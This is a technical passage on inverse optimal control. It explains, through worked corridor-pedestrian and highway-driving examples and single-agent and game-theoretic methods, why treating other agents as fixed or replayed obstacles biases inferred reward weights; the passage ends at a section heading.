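# Why Treating Other Agents as Fixed Obstacles Biases Inferred Reward Weights

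## Inferring reward weights from behaviour

Inverse optimal control is the problem of working out what an agent wants from how it moves. An agent is anything that chooses its actions with some aim, such as a pedestrian, a driver or a robot. Optimal control computes the best behaviour for a given goal. To solve the inverse problem, researchers assume that the behaviour they observe was at least roughly the best available, and look for a goal that would explain it. Many computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, and use the answers to predict what people will do next and to teach machines a task from examples. Most of the methods deal with one agent at a time, which causes problems when researchers apply them to agents that respond to one another.

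Suppose a woman and a man walk towards each other down a corridor, and each moves about 40 centimetres to the right so that they pass without touching. An observer wants to infer how much the woman values clearance, the free space between herself and someone else, relative to the trouble of leaving her line. If the man had been a pillar, the observer could infer this from her 40 centimetres, because that was how far she was willing to move for clearance. But the man moved too, so she may care little about clearance, or she may care a great deal and have counted on him to supply half of it. The observer cannot tell which from the two paths alone.

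People do adjust to each other in this way. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, filmed forty volunteers walking down a corridor alone, then past a person told to stand still in the middle, then past someone walking the other way. The volunteers slightly preferred to pass the standing person on the right. This preference was much stronger when both people were walking, which the researchers attributed to mutual adjustment. They measured which side people chose, not how much people valued clearance, so the study shows that walkers react to each other but not how those reactions affect inferred reward weights.

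Sometimes the adjustment fails and both people step towards the same wall. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, had 45 pairs walk towards each other head-on. Such hesitation was so rare that they had to add trials in which screens told each walker which way to go. Even then, some pairs sent to the same side adjusted and passed smoothly.

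### Features, weights and the two ways of fitting them

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's states and actions over time: where the woman was at each moment and how she moved next. A feature is something measurable about a moment, such as speed, effort or distance from another person. A reward weight is a number that measures how much the agent cares about one feature. The standard assumption is that the reward of a moment is a weighted sum:

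reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where each f is a feature and each w its weight. The reward of a trajectory is the total over all its moments. Many papers work with cost instead, which is the negative of reward, so an agent that maximises reward minimises cost. The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can itself be a curved function of the situation, like squared speed. It does leave the choice of features to the researcher.

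Suppose the man stands still and the woman sidesteps a metres. She gains c for each metre of clearance and loses ea² to effort, so her reward is ca − ea². If her step maximised this reward, a slightly longer or shorter one would not have improved it, so the slope of the reward at that step, c − 2ea, must be zero. If she stepped 0.4 metres, we can infer that c = 0.8e.

One family of methods applies this condition directly. For wrong weights, the slope at the observed behaviour is not zero. With c = 1 and e = 1, for example, it is 0.2. The size of this slope is the optimality residual, which measures how far the observed behaviour is from meeting the conditions for optimal behaviour under the candidate weights. A real trajectory has at least one such condition for each of its many actions, so the method looks for the weights that make all the residuals small together. The idea goes back to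 Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, who estimated objectives from optimal or nearly optimal choices in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011). Limits on movement add terms to these conditions, and *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023) gives those terms in full. If the woman's shoulder is against the wall, for example, her slope need not be zero, because the wall explains why she goes no further.

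Residual methods are fast. When the reward is linear in the weights, the search is convex, so it cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum, and the observer never has to compute how the agent should have moved. However, these methods need a complete record of states and actions, as Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*. They also cope less well with noise. In the simulations of *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (2020), one such method was computationally efficient but less robust to noisy data than two likelihood-based methods.

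The other common approach builds the noise in from the start. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the agent as someone who usually chooses well but not always. In their maximum-entropy model the probability of a trajectory is

P(trajectory) = exp(reward of trajectory) / Z

where Z is the same exponential added up over every trajectory that the agent could have taken. Two equally good trajectories are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The observer then picks the weights under which the recorded behaviour has the highest probability. At those weights the model's average for each feature matches the average in the data.

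Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as miles on each type of road and number of left turns. On trips held back for testing, the route the model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

Z is hard to compute because nobody can list every path through an open space. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid this problem by considering only small departures from the observed trajectory. Their method, CIOC, therefore requires only that the behaviour be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved it. It can learn from a driver who takes every turn perfectly but has chosen a poor route. The likelihood is high when the reward has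 a slope near zero at the observed behaviour and falls steeply on either side. Both families of methods therefore look at how small changes to the agent's own actions would have affected its reward.

### Why only ratios count, and where the noise goes

The corridor calculation fixed only the ratio of c to e. If both weights are multiplied by ten, the best sidestep is still 40 centimetres. If both are zero, every sidestep is equally good, so the observed one passes the test trivially. Ziebart and colleagues give all-zero weights as their example of why recovering exact weights is an ill-posed problem. Researchers therefore add a normalisation, a rule that fixes the overall size of the weights. Peters and colleagues, in their simplest example, keep the weights positive and make them sum to one. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the taxi drivers' costs in seconds, using a mile of interstate at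 65 miles per hour as the reference. Whatever the rule, a statement such as "the method halved the clearance weight" is meaningful only relative to another weight, here effort.

In the maximum-entropy model, increasing all the weights by the same factor describes a walker who has the same priorities but behaves more consistently. With c = 40 and e = 50, the model predicts sidesteps in a bell curve centred on 40 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10. With c = 160 and e = 200, the centre stays the same and the standard deviation drops to 5. Levine and Koltun make the same point when they describe the model's expert as more deterministic when the stakes are high.

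Behavioural data cannot separate how much is at stake from how carefully the agent chooses. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show this for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They add a separate number for noise, the temperature, and show that behaviour depends only on the weights divided by the temperature, so a careful player with little to win can behave the same way as a careless player with a lot to win. The weights are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not single out one set. They restore identifiability by fixing the overall size (the norm) of the weight vector. When they assumed a norm between a tenth and ten times the true value, the relative sizes of the estimated weights were still about right.

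That is reassuring about ratios, but it holds only if the scale is free to absorb the mistake. Most current Bayesian methods, which start from prior beliefs about the reward, require the designer to set the noise level in advance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a wrong setting can bias what the method learns, and reports that slightly underrating the agent's rationality seems safer than overrating it.

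Bias here means an error in the recovered weights that does not vanish with more data. If the observer watches the woman pass a pillar a thousand times, the random variation in her steps averages out, but any error caused by a wrong assumption about why she steps aside remains.

### When the other person can choose too

Once the man can move, each walker's best sidestep depends on the other's, so "optimal" needs a new definition. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent can do better by changing only its own plan. Both walkers keeping to their right is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching, and so is both keeping left. Both heading for the same wall is not an equilibrium, because either would do better to go the other way. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (2024) reproduces this last case in simulation and finds it less likely when the two people have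 compatible habits about which side to pass on.

Real walkers are not perfectly rational, and Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, extend the maximum-entropy model to cover them. In their model, the probability that an agent chooses an action rises exponentially with how good that action is, given how the others tend to behave. Inferring the rewards of several agents together, assuming that their behaviour is an equilibrium, is called an inverse game. This method has its own ambiguity. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds that many combinations of the players' weights can produce the same equilibrium.

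The equilibrium depends on what the agents can see. In open-loop play, each agent commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start, as if both walkers in the corridor looked up once, planned every step and then shut their eyes. In feedback play, each agent follows a rule that responds to the current state, and the others take that rule into account. Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, treat these as two extremes and also allow for one-sided cases, which would include one walker watching another who isn't looking.

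Open-loop and feedback play differ in what stays fixed when we check whether the woman could have done better. In open-loop play, she compares her path with other paths while the man's steps stay the same. In feedback play, his rule for choosing steps stays the same, so his steps can change in response to hers. The reaction slope is the change in one agent's action for each unit of change in the other's. If she moves ten centimetres further over and he responds by moving four centimetres less, his reaction slope is −0.4. In open-loop play, the slope is zero because his steps are held fixed.

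*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the same costs produce different trajectories under open-loop and feedback play. A leader wants a chaser to end up at a certain spot and dislikes effort, while the chaser wants to catch the leader. Under open-loop play, the chaser's steps are already settled, so the leader cannot influence them and does best by standing still. Under feedback play, the chaser follows wherever the leader goes, so the leader has a reason to walk. An observer who assumed open-loop play could not explain the leader's walking by any weight on the chaser's position. Li and colleagues warn that open-loop methods may recover the wrong costs from feedback play.

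The gap is sometimes narrower. *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a broad class of two-player games of pure conflict, a trajectory from either kind of equilibrium also meets the first-order optimality conditions of the other. The two often diverge greatly in games that are not pure conflict, such as the corridor, where neither walker wants a collision. Even so, according to *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026), most research on such games computes open-loop equilibria, which are usually much easier to find.

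### What "fixed obstacle" can mean

Researchers who want to avoid games altogether study one agent and treat the rest as obstacles. The phrase covers three quite different assumptions.

The crudest way to model another agent is as an obstacle that stands still, like the person in the middle of the corridor in Moussaïd and colleagues' experiment. Hardly anyone would model traffic that way.

A better model lets the obstacle move along a predicted path, for instance straight ahead at its present speed. However accurate the prediction is, it ignores what the studied agent is about to do. People can serve as such obstacles in experiments. Huber, Su and colleagues (2014), in *Adjustments of Speed and Path when Avoiding Collisions with Another Pedestrian*, had walkers cross the path of a person who moved at various angles and speeds but did not react. Sato and colleagues note that pre-programmed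 avatars in virtual reality have the same limitation.

The strongest version replays the path that the other agent actually took. In *DriveMLP* (2026), a method for training self-driving cars, the other cars follow their recorded trajectories whatever the car in training does. This is deliberate, because the training scores the car by its distance from a recorded expert's path, which would no longer be a valid reference if the other cars reacted. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by contrast, the surrounding cars start on their recorded paths, but a simple rule slows them down when the studied car gets too close.

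Replay is the strongest version because it puts the other agent in the right place at every moment and needs no forecast that could go wrong. It still makes the obstacle assumption, inferring one agent's reward as if the others would have moved the same way whatever that agent did. From here on, "obstacle" means a replayed one unless the text specifies a standing obstacle or a predicted path. In the corridor, the man takes the same 40-centimetre step even in the imagined case where the woman walks straight at him.

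## The case for treating other agents as moving obstacles

Replaying the man's recorded path reduces a two-person problem to a one-person problem, for which good methods already exist. The usual choice is CIOC, which Levine and Koltun designed for continuous movements such as those of a robot arm or a car. The observer needs to know where the other people went, but not what they wanted or how they would have reacted.

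### How CIOC works

CIOC starts from the maximum-entropy model and approximates Z, the total over all the alternative trajectories. Let u be the list of actions that the agent took, ũ any alternative list, and r the total reward. Near the recorded actions, CIOC replaces r with its second-order expansion:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

The gradient g lists the slope of the reward with respect to each action. The Hessian H is a table of curvatures, which describe how fast those slopes change. The exponential of this expression is a bell curve in many dimensions, and the area under a bell curve has a known formula, so nobody has to add up the alternatives one by one. The log-likelihood of the recorded behaviour becomes

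log P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − ½d log 2π

where d is the number of action values. On a peak the curvatures are negative, so the first term is zero if all the slopes are zero and negative otherwise. The second term is larger when the reward falls away more steeply around the recorded path. The best weights therefore put that path on top of a sharp peak.

In the corridor with a standing man, the woman's reward was ca − ea², so g = c − 2ea and H = −2e. The formula describes a bell curve for her sidestep, centred on c/2e with variance 1/2e. The average of her sidesteps over many passes therefore determines the ratio of the weights, and the spread of the sidesteps determines the weights' overall size.

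A real trajectory may contain hundreds of actions, each of which affects every later state. Working with the full Hessian takes time that grows with the cube of the trajectory's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to time proportional to the length by linearising the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. For small departures from the recorded path, they assume that

xₜ ≈ Aₜxₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

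where A describes how a small displacement at one moment carries over to the next and B describes how far a small change of action displaces the agent. The approximation ignores any curvature in the dynamics, such as the way a car's turning depends on its speed.

With a quadratic reward and linear dynamics, the observer can work backwards from the end of the trajectory. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, summarise this recursion before extending it to several agents. For one agent it comes down to two equations:

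Qₜ(xₜ₋₁, uₜ) = r(xₜ, uₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(xₜ)

Vₜ(xₜ₋₁) = log ∫ exp Qₜ(xₜ₋₁, u) du

Q is the value of taking an action in a given state, including all later rewards. V is the value of the state, a soft maximum of Q over the available actions. V is zero after the last action, so the last Q is just the final reward. The observer computes V from that Q, uses it to get Q one step earlier, and repeats this back to the start. If Q is quadratic, V is quadratic too, so every step has an exact formula.

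The maximum-entropy model makes an action's probability proportional to exp Q. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, is therefore a bell curve over actions at every moment. The centre of the curve shifts in proportion to the agent's deviation from the recorded path, and its width depends on how sharply Q curves. Levine and Koltun also evaluated the likelihood directly, without the recursion, and got similar results.

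The last step is to maximize the likelihood. For a trial set of weights, the observer adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions, calculates how the sum would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to increase it. The observer never has to solve the forward problem of how the agent ought to have moved. Bad initial weights can put the recorded path in a valley of the reward, where the log-determinant is undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore add a dummy feature that makes every path a peak, double its weight until the formula works, and then reduce that weight to zero as the search continues.

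### Where the other agents come in

Other agents enter the reward only through its features. In Levine and Koltun's driving test, the features were the car's speed, its distance from the lane centre, and smooth bump functions placed in front of, behind and beside the other cars. CIOC learned three driving styles from short human demonstrations. The model of the aggressive driver averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour, compared with 158.2 in demonstrations held back for testing. The model of the tailgater was less accurate, averaging 97.5 compared with 115.3, though like the human it spent most of its time close behind other cars.

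To compute such a bump from recorded traffic, the observer looks up the other car's position at each moment, just as one would look up the position of a kerb. To compute the gradient, CIOC applies small changes to the studied driver's actions and carries them forward through A and B to that driver's later positions, while the other car's recorded positions stay fixed. The obstacle assumption therefore consists of leaving out one derivative, the change in the other car's position when the studied driver acts differently, and requires no extra step in the algorithm.

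The man's recorded path still affects the inferred weight. Suppose the first few centimetres of clearance in the corridor matter more than later ones, and the woman's reward is c log(a + b) − ea², where a is her sidestep and b is his. The slope of her reward with respect to her own step is c/(a + b) − 2ea. With both steps at 0.4 metres, the slope is zero when c = 0.64e. An observer who treated the man as a pillar would set b to zero and get c = 0.32e, half as much. The estimate is higher under replay because it accounts for the woman moving 40 centimetres when the man was already supplying another 40.

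### Why researchers used it for drivers

Neumeyer and colleagues point out that some researchers have used game theory for planning but inferred the rewards as if nobody reacted. They cite *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) and *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019), which both aimed to have self-driving cars account for how people respond to them. According to Neumeyer and colleagues, both papers inferred rewards with single-agent CIOC, treating the other agents as moving obstacles.

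The inference procedure behind the first example appears in more detail in a doctoral thesis by Sadigh (2017), *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. The human driver's reward is a weighted sum of features for the road's edges, the lane centre, speed, heading and closeness to other cars. Write R for that total reward, u_H for the human's actions and u_R for the robot car's. The probability of the human's actions is

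P(u_H) = exp R(u_R, u_H) / ∫ exp R(u_R, ũ_H) dũ_H

The formula encodes the obstacle assumption because the integral is over everything the human might have done, while u_R is the same in the numerator and denominator.

The assumption was a fair description of this data. Sadigh recorded one person driving among several autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. Those cars would have moved the same way whatever the person did, so replaying them introduced no error, provided the driver realised they would not react.

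Sadigh's planner also fits an inference method that holds the robot's plan fixed. The robot car chooses a plan, and the human computes the best response to it without trying to influence it. This is a Stackelberg game, with the car as leader and the human as follower. Because the follower takes the leader's plan as given, holding that plan fixed is the right way to infer the follower's weights. Sadigh prefers this to a full game, in which each side tries to influence the other, because the full game is intractable when states and actions are continuous and because people tend not to play Nash equilibria in everyday tasks.

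The thesis objects strongly to robots that plan by treating people as moving obstacles. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had already argued that such robots drive defensively because they ignore their own influence on others. But a robot can still account for its influence on a person who treats it as an obstacle.

Schwarting and colleagues used real highway trajectories from the public NGSIM dataset. They represented each driver's selfishness or altruism as an angle, whose cosine multiplies the driver's own reward and whose sine multiplies the other driver's. The probability of a driver's actions, given everyone else's, is proportional to the exponential of this combined reward. As in Sadigh's formula, the other drivers' actions are held fixed, so the alternatives vary one driver at a time. Neumeyer and colleagues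 describe the planner in both examples as a Stackelberg game, but Schwarting and colleagues use that game only as an introduction. Their planner computes a Nash equilibrium, in which every driver responds to every other.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, followed the same pattern to find out whether drivers care about inconveniencing others. They took 153 lane changes to the left from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California, fitted weights to 100 of them and tested the result on the other 53. They expanded the cost in one driver's actions and held the other's fixed, though their planner has the robot car anticipate how a human will respond. The cars around these drivers had people in them who could brake or close a gap, unlike the cars in Sadigh's recordings. The obstacle assumption was therefore a simplification, and its accuracy depended on how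 much the drivers changing lanes counted on such reactions.

The simplification saved a great deal of work. Neumeyer and colleagues note that most other maximum-entropy methods for several agents have to train the agents by trial and error or draw random samples during inference, and both are hard to do well when the agents interact. With replay, an observer can fit each driver separately. If the features describe one driver badly, the error affects only that driver's weights.

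The observer also doesn't need to know what the other drivers want, or even assume that they want anything consistently. If the man in the corridor is drunk and the woman correctly foresees where he will stagger, the observer can still infer from her sidestep how she values clearance. An equilibrium model would have to explain his steps as well as hers, and specify which equilibrium the two walkers were playing. Replay doesn't require choosing an equilibrium, because the recording already shows which side they took.

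Researchers who model traffic as a game still treat some cars as obstacles, because a game among all the cars on a busy road would be far too large. In one highway scene, Schwarting and colleagues treat two cars as players and the other fifty as obstacles. Sun and colleagues model an interaction between two drivers and treat the surrounding vehicles as moving obstacles. In practice, then, researchers must choose how many of the other agents to treat as obstacles.

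### When the shortcut is exact

The obstacle assumption can also be defended on theoretical grounds, because it is exact in open-loop play. *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, by Molloy, Inga and colleagues, sets out the mathematics for any number of players in continuous time. Let x be the players' joint state and uᵢ the actions of player i. The dynamics are dx/dt = F(x, u₁, …, u_N), and player i wants to minimise the total over time of a cost wᵢᵀφᵢ, where φᵢ lists the features and wᵢ their weights.

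In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player's actions minimise that player's cost while the other players' action sequences stay fixed. The conditions for this use a quantity called the Hamiltonian, which combines the cost of the present moment with the effect of present actions on the future:

ℋᵢ = wᵢᵀφᵢ(x, u₁, …, u_N) + λᵢᵀF(x, u₁, …, u_N)

The new symbol λᵢ, the costate, works like a list of prices. For each part of the state, it tells how much player i's remaining cost would rise if that part were nudged upwards at that moment. Two conditions must then hold throughout the game:

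dλᵢ/dt = −∂ℋᵢ/∂x, with λᵢ = 0 at the end

∂ℋᵢ/∂uᵢ = 0

The costate equation keeps the costates consistent over time. They are zero at the end of the game because no cost remains. The gradient condition means that a slightly different action would not lower the player's total cost, since an increase later would cancel any reduction now. It applies whenever the player's action is not at a limit, such as full braking.

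Neither condition contains another player's weights or multipliers. The other players' actions appear only as fixed functions of time, and both derivatives are taken with those actions held fixed. For player i, these are exactly the conditions of a single-agent problem in which everyone else's actions are set in advance.

Finding an equilibrium is hard because each player's best actions depend on the others' best actions, so all the players' problems have to be solved together. An observer inferring rewards from behaviour already has everyone's actions. With those actions filled in, each player's optimality conditions can be solved separately, and the inverse game splits into one single-agent problem per player. This split would fail in feedback play, because the costate equation would need a further term for the other players' reactions.

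Molloy and colleagues turn the conditions into two residual methods. The first looks for the weights and costates that come closest to satisfying both conditions. The second makes the costate equation hold exactly and measures only how far the gradient condition is from being satisfied at a few chosen times. Each method solves one differential equation per player and then does some matrix algebra. Neither has to solve the game itself, whereas some earlier methods solved a game or a control problem again for every trial set of weights.

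Molloy and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated encounter between two players who try not to collide in mid-air, similar to a model of how birds avoid each other. Each player had seven features (closeness to the other player, acceleration in three directions and position in three directions), and the players weighted them differently. Molloy and colleagues computed an open-loop equilibrium and gave the methods the resulting trajectories. Working on one player at a time, the methods recovered all the weights to within 0.05% and 0.17% respectively, and the remaining error came from the equation solver's numerical tolerance. The second method needed the players' actions at only three moments.

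This accuracy requires, among other things, that the others follow their recorded paths, because a standing or wrongly predicted obstacle gives the wrong slope, as the pillar did in the corridor. The equations hold the others' actions fixed, not their positions. For walkers and cars, which move only under their own power, fixing the actions also fixes the positions. But if two people are carrying a table, one person's push moves the other, so the observer would have to replay the pushes instead of the paths.

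The observer also needs complete and accurate records. Molloy and colleagues supplied exact states and actions, and they leave noisy trajectories as an open problem. Noise in the behaviour itself is a subtler problem, because an observer using replay assumes the woman knew exactly what the man would do. Suppose he sidesteps 30 centimetres half the time and 50 the other half, and she always steps 40 because she cannot tell which is coming. With the curved clearance reward from before, a step of 40 is best for her on average if c = 0.63e. A least-squares fit of the residuals to the replayed paths gives about 0.62e, a small error that more data would not remove.

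Accurate weights also require the right features. Sun and colleagues fitted their lane changes with and without a feature for courtesy, which measures the extra cost a driver imposes on someone else, and fixed the weight on reaching the target lane at 1 in both fits. Adding courtesy cut the weight on keeping to the speed limit from 20,800 to 196 and raised one of the comfort weights from 580 to 67,000. Both fits used the same drivers and the same obstacle assumption, so omitting a feature can by itself change weights more than a hundredfold, and inferring everyone's rewards together would not fix this.

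Even then, the trajectories must contain enough information to determine a unique set of weights. A short recording, or one in which the state never changes, may not. In a one-player example, where there are no other players to react, the first of Molloy and colleagues' methods could not determine the weights uniquely, but the second could.

The remaining requirement is open-loop play, which means that the others don't react to the agent and the agent doesn't expect them to. A driver in Sadigh's recordings who wrongly expected the scripted cars to brake would have driven closer to them, and the fitted weights would have understated how much that driver cared about clearance. In the corridor, c = 0.64e is exactly right if the woman treats the man's 40 centimetres as fixed when she chooses her own step. If she expects him to step further aside when she steps less, moving over gains her less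 clearance than the calculation assumes.

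## How ignoring reactions distorts the recovered weights

The woman expects the man to make up for a short step. This gives her a reason to step less far, unrelated to how much she values clearance. An observer who treats his recorded path as fixed misses this reason and attributes her short step to a low clearance weight.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are constructed, and distances are in units of 10 centimetres. The woman sidesteps by a. The man sees this and then sidesteps by b. Each of them would like D = 10 units of clearance, and each pays for effort and for any clearance still missing:

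woman's cost = a² + w(D − a − b)²

man's cost = b² + v(D − a − b)²

The true weights are w = 1 and v = 2/3. The missing clearance, D − a − b, is the shortfall.

The man chooses after her step is settled. The slope of his cost is zero when b equals v times the shortfall, which gives b = 0.4(10 − a). For every unit she adds, he reduces b by 0.4, so his reaction slope is −0.4.

The woman foresees this. Each extra unit she sidesteps will cut the shortfall by only 0.6, because he will sidestep 0.4 less in response. The slope of her cost is therefore 2a − 2w × 0.6 × shortfall, which is zero at a = 2.65. The man then steps 2.94, which leaves a shortfall of 4.41.

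An observer who replays the man's path holds b at 2.94 whatever the woman does. Her slope then becomes 2a − 2w × shortfall, which is zero when w = 2.65/4.41 = 0.6, but the true weight is 1. The estimate is too low because the observer assumes that each unit of her step gained her a full unit of clearance, when she knew that it would gain her 0.6.

The same calculation for the man gives 2.94/4.41 = 2/3, which is correct, because her step was already settled when he chose.

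If both walkers move at the same time, neither can react to the other. The equilibrium steps are 3.75 and 2.5, and the observer recovers w = 1. The woman has the same preferences as before but moves 11 centimetres further, because she no longer expects the man to make up for a short step.

| Order of play | Her step | His step | Shortfall | Her weight if his path is replayed | Her weight if he is taken to stand still |
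|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She moves first | 2.65 | 2.94 | 4.41 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Both move at once | 3.75 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last column shows how much worse the error gets when the observer treats the man as a standing obstacle. When she moves first, an observer who ignores his step puts the shortfall at 7.35 instead of 4.41, which multiplies her inferred weight by 0.6. Ignoring his reaction multiplies it by 0.6 again. When both move at once, the observer makes only the mistake about the shortfall.

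### Which way the error goes, and for whom

If the woman expects a reaction slope of s, the observer who replays the man's path recovers

recovered weight = w(1 + s)

The bias has the same sign as the slope of the man's response. If he steps less when she steps more, she looks less concerned about clearance than she is. If he instead stepped more when she did, with a slope of +0.4, the recovered weight would be 1.4, making her look more concerned than she is.

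This version of the rule assumes that both agents' actions change the feature in the same direction, as two sidesteps do. That assumption fails for a driver who wants more space from the car behind. If the driver pulls ahead by ten metres and the car behind closes up by four, the slope is +0.4, but the driver has gained only six metres and the recovered weight is again too low. The weight is too low whenever the reaction undoes part of the agent's gain, and too high whenever the reaction adds to it.

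The bias affects the weight inferred for the agent who anticipates the other's reactions. The slope in the formula is the one the woman expects, even if she is wrong. If she correctly guesses where the man will step but doesn't realise that he is reacting to her, her weight is still recovered correctly.

The observer also recovers a lower clearance weight for her when the man values clearance more. His reaction slope in this example is −v/(1 + v), so the observer recovers w/(1 + v). With v = 4 instead of 2/3, the observer would recover a weight of 0.2.

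The observer can't detect this distortion from the fit. If the two pass each other a thousand times, always moving in the same order but wanting different amounts of clearance on different days, her step is always 0.6 times the shortfall, so a single weight of 0.6 explains every encounter perfectly.

Economists meet the same problem when they infer a firm's costs from its prices. A firm deciding how much to produce has to guess whether its rivals will cut their own output in response. If it sells q units at price P, the price changes by P′ for each extra unit on the market, and it expects a reaction slope of s, then its best output satisfies

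marginal cost = P + qP′(1 + s)

Suppose the price is 10 and qP′ is −4. An economist who assumes that rivals don't react infers a marginal cost of 6, while one who assumes they react with a slope of −0.4 infers 7.6. Genesove and Mullin explain that an economist can either assume a particular model of competition and infer the cost directly, or estimate the firms' conduct together with their costs. The second approach requires changes in demand that do more than scale prices up or down. The observer in the corridor similarly needs encounters in which the man's ability to react varies, because her step alone determines only the product w(1 + s).

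The estimate of the man's weight is unbiased, but if he had several weights, the data might not determine them. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a follower that responds to a leader's policy. If the follower has n possible actions, the frequencies with which it chooses them provide n − 1 equations for its weights. With more weights than equations, different rewards fit equally well, and they may predict different responses once the leader changes its policy. Bergerault et al. prove that for some games, no method that sees the follower respond to only one policy can reliably learn a reward good enough for the leader to plan with, even from unlimited data.

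### The missing term in feedback play

Real encounters involve many actions, and each one changes the situation to which the others respond next. Let xₜ be the joint state, F the dynamics, so that xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ), gᵢ agent i's cost at one moment and πⱼ the rule by which agent j chooses its action from the state. Agent i's costate, the list of prices from the open-loop conditions, now satisfies

λₜ = ∂gᵢ/∂x + λₜ₊₁ ∂F/∂x + Σⱼ (∂gᵢ/∂uⱼ + λₜ₊₁ ∂F/∂uⱼ) ∂πⱼ/∂x

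where the sum runs over all the other agents. The part before the sum is the open-loop equation in discrete time. Gupta and colleagues derive the two-agent version by adding a constraint that forces the other agent to follow its rule.

The bracket measures how much a small change in agent j's action changes agent i's cost, both immediately and through everything that follows. The last factor is the slope of agent j's reaction to the state. Their product is the extra cost or benefit to agent i from agent j's response. The obstacle assumption drops the entire sum of these products.

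In the corridor, each extra unit of the man's step changes the woman's cost by −2w × shortfall, or −8.82. His slope is −0.4, so he steps 0.4 units less for each extra unit she steps, which adds −0.4 × −8.82 = 3.53 to her cost. This is the term the observer leaves out.

The sum is zero if the others don't react, as in open-loop play, or if the bracket is zero. Gupta and colleagues use the second possibility to explain why the two kinds of play give such similar conditions in two-player zero-sum games. At the last moment, the opponent has chosen an action at which the slope of its own cost with respect to that action is zero. Agent i's cost is the negative of the opponent's, so its slope with respect to that action is zero too. The same argument applies to every earlier moment, working backwards.

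The argument also applies to agents who share exactly the same cost, since an action that is best for one is best for the other. The bias therefore requires agents whose interests partly align and partly conflict. In the corridor, both people want clearance, but each would rather the other made room.

Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, show where the same term enters CIOC. They present an early version of the multi-agent method that Neumeyer and colleagues later published. Near the recorded paths, the other agent's average action is

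μⱼ = ν + Πxᵢ + Ωxⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two agents' deviations from their recorded positions. The matrix Π contains agent j's reaction slopes with respect to agent i's position. It appears in every additional term of the recursion for how agent i's value curves with its own position, so setting Π to zero turns that recursion back into CIOC's.

The structure is similar in continuous time. In *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025), each player's future cost depends on the matrix A − ΣBⱼKⱼ, where A describes how the state would evolve without any actions, Bⱼ describes the effect of player j's actions, and Kⱼ describes how strongly player j responds to each part of the state. An observer who treats the other players' actions as fixed keeps only the studied player's term in the sum.

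The missing term is hard to restore because a recording shows what the man did at each moment but not what he would have done if the woman had been somewhere else. The observer has to estimate his rule from varied encounters or calculate it from his own costs. The calculation is nested, because his best rule now depends on how she will respond later, which depends on how he will respond after that. *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (2021) approximates the slopes of these rules, which avoids third and higher derivatives of the costs and constraints.

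If several people respond to the woman's step, the distortion in her weight depends on the sum of their slopes. Ten people with slopes of −0.04 together distort it as much as one person with a slope of −0.4, so reactions don't become negligible just because there are many agents.

In *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games*, Cohen and Jian (2026) work out how weak the interactions have to be. Their players have linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and affect each other only through those costs. Cohen and Jian start from a reference game in which a player's cost may depend on where the others are, but not on anything that combines their positions with its own, such as the distance between them. No player has a reason to react to the others in that game, so the open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide.

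They then change the costs by an amount ε, which can introduce such combinations. The mean-square difference between the two equilibria is at most a constant times N³ε², where N is the number of players. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N², this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, the bound grows with N and no longer shows that the equilibria are close. A pedestrian who mainly watches the three nearest people fits neither case, because those interactions stay just as strong however large the crowd is.

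### A formula for the bias

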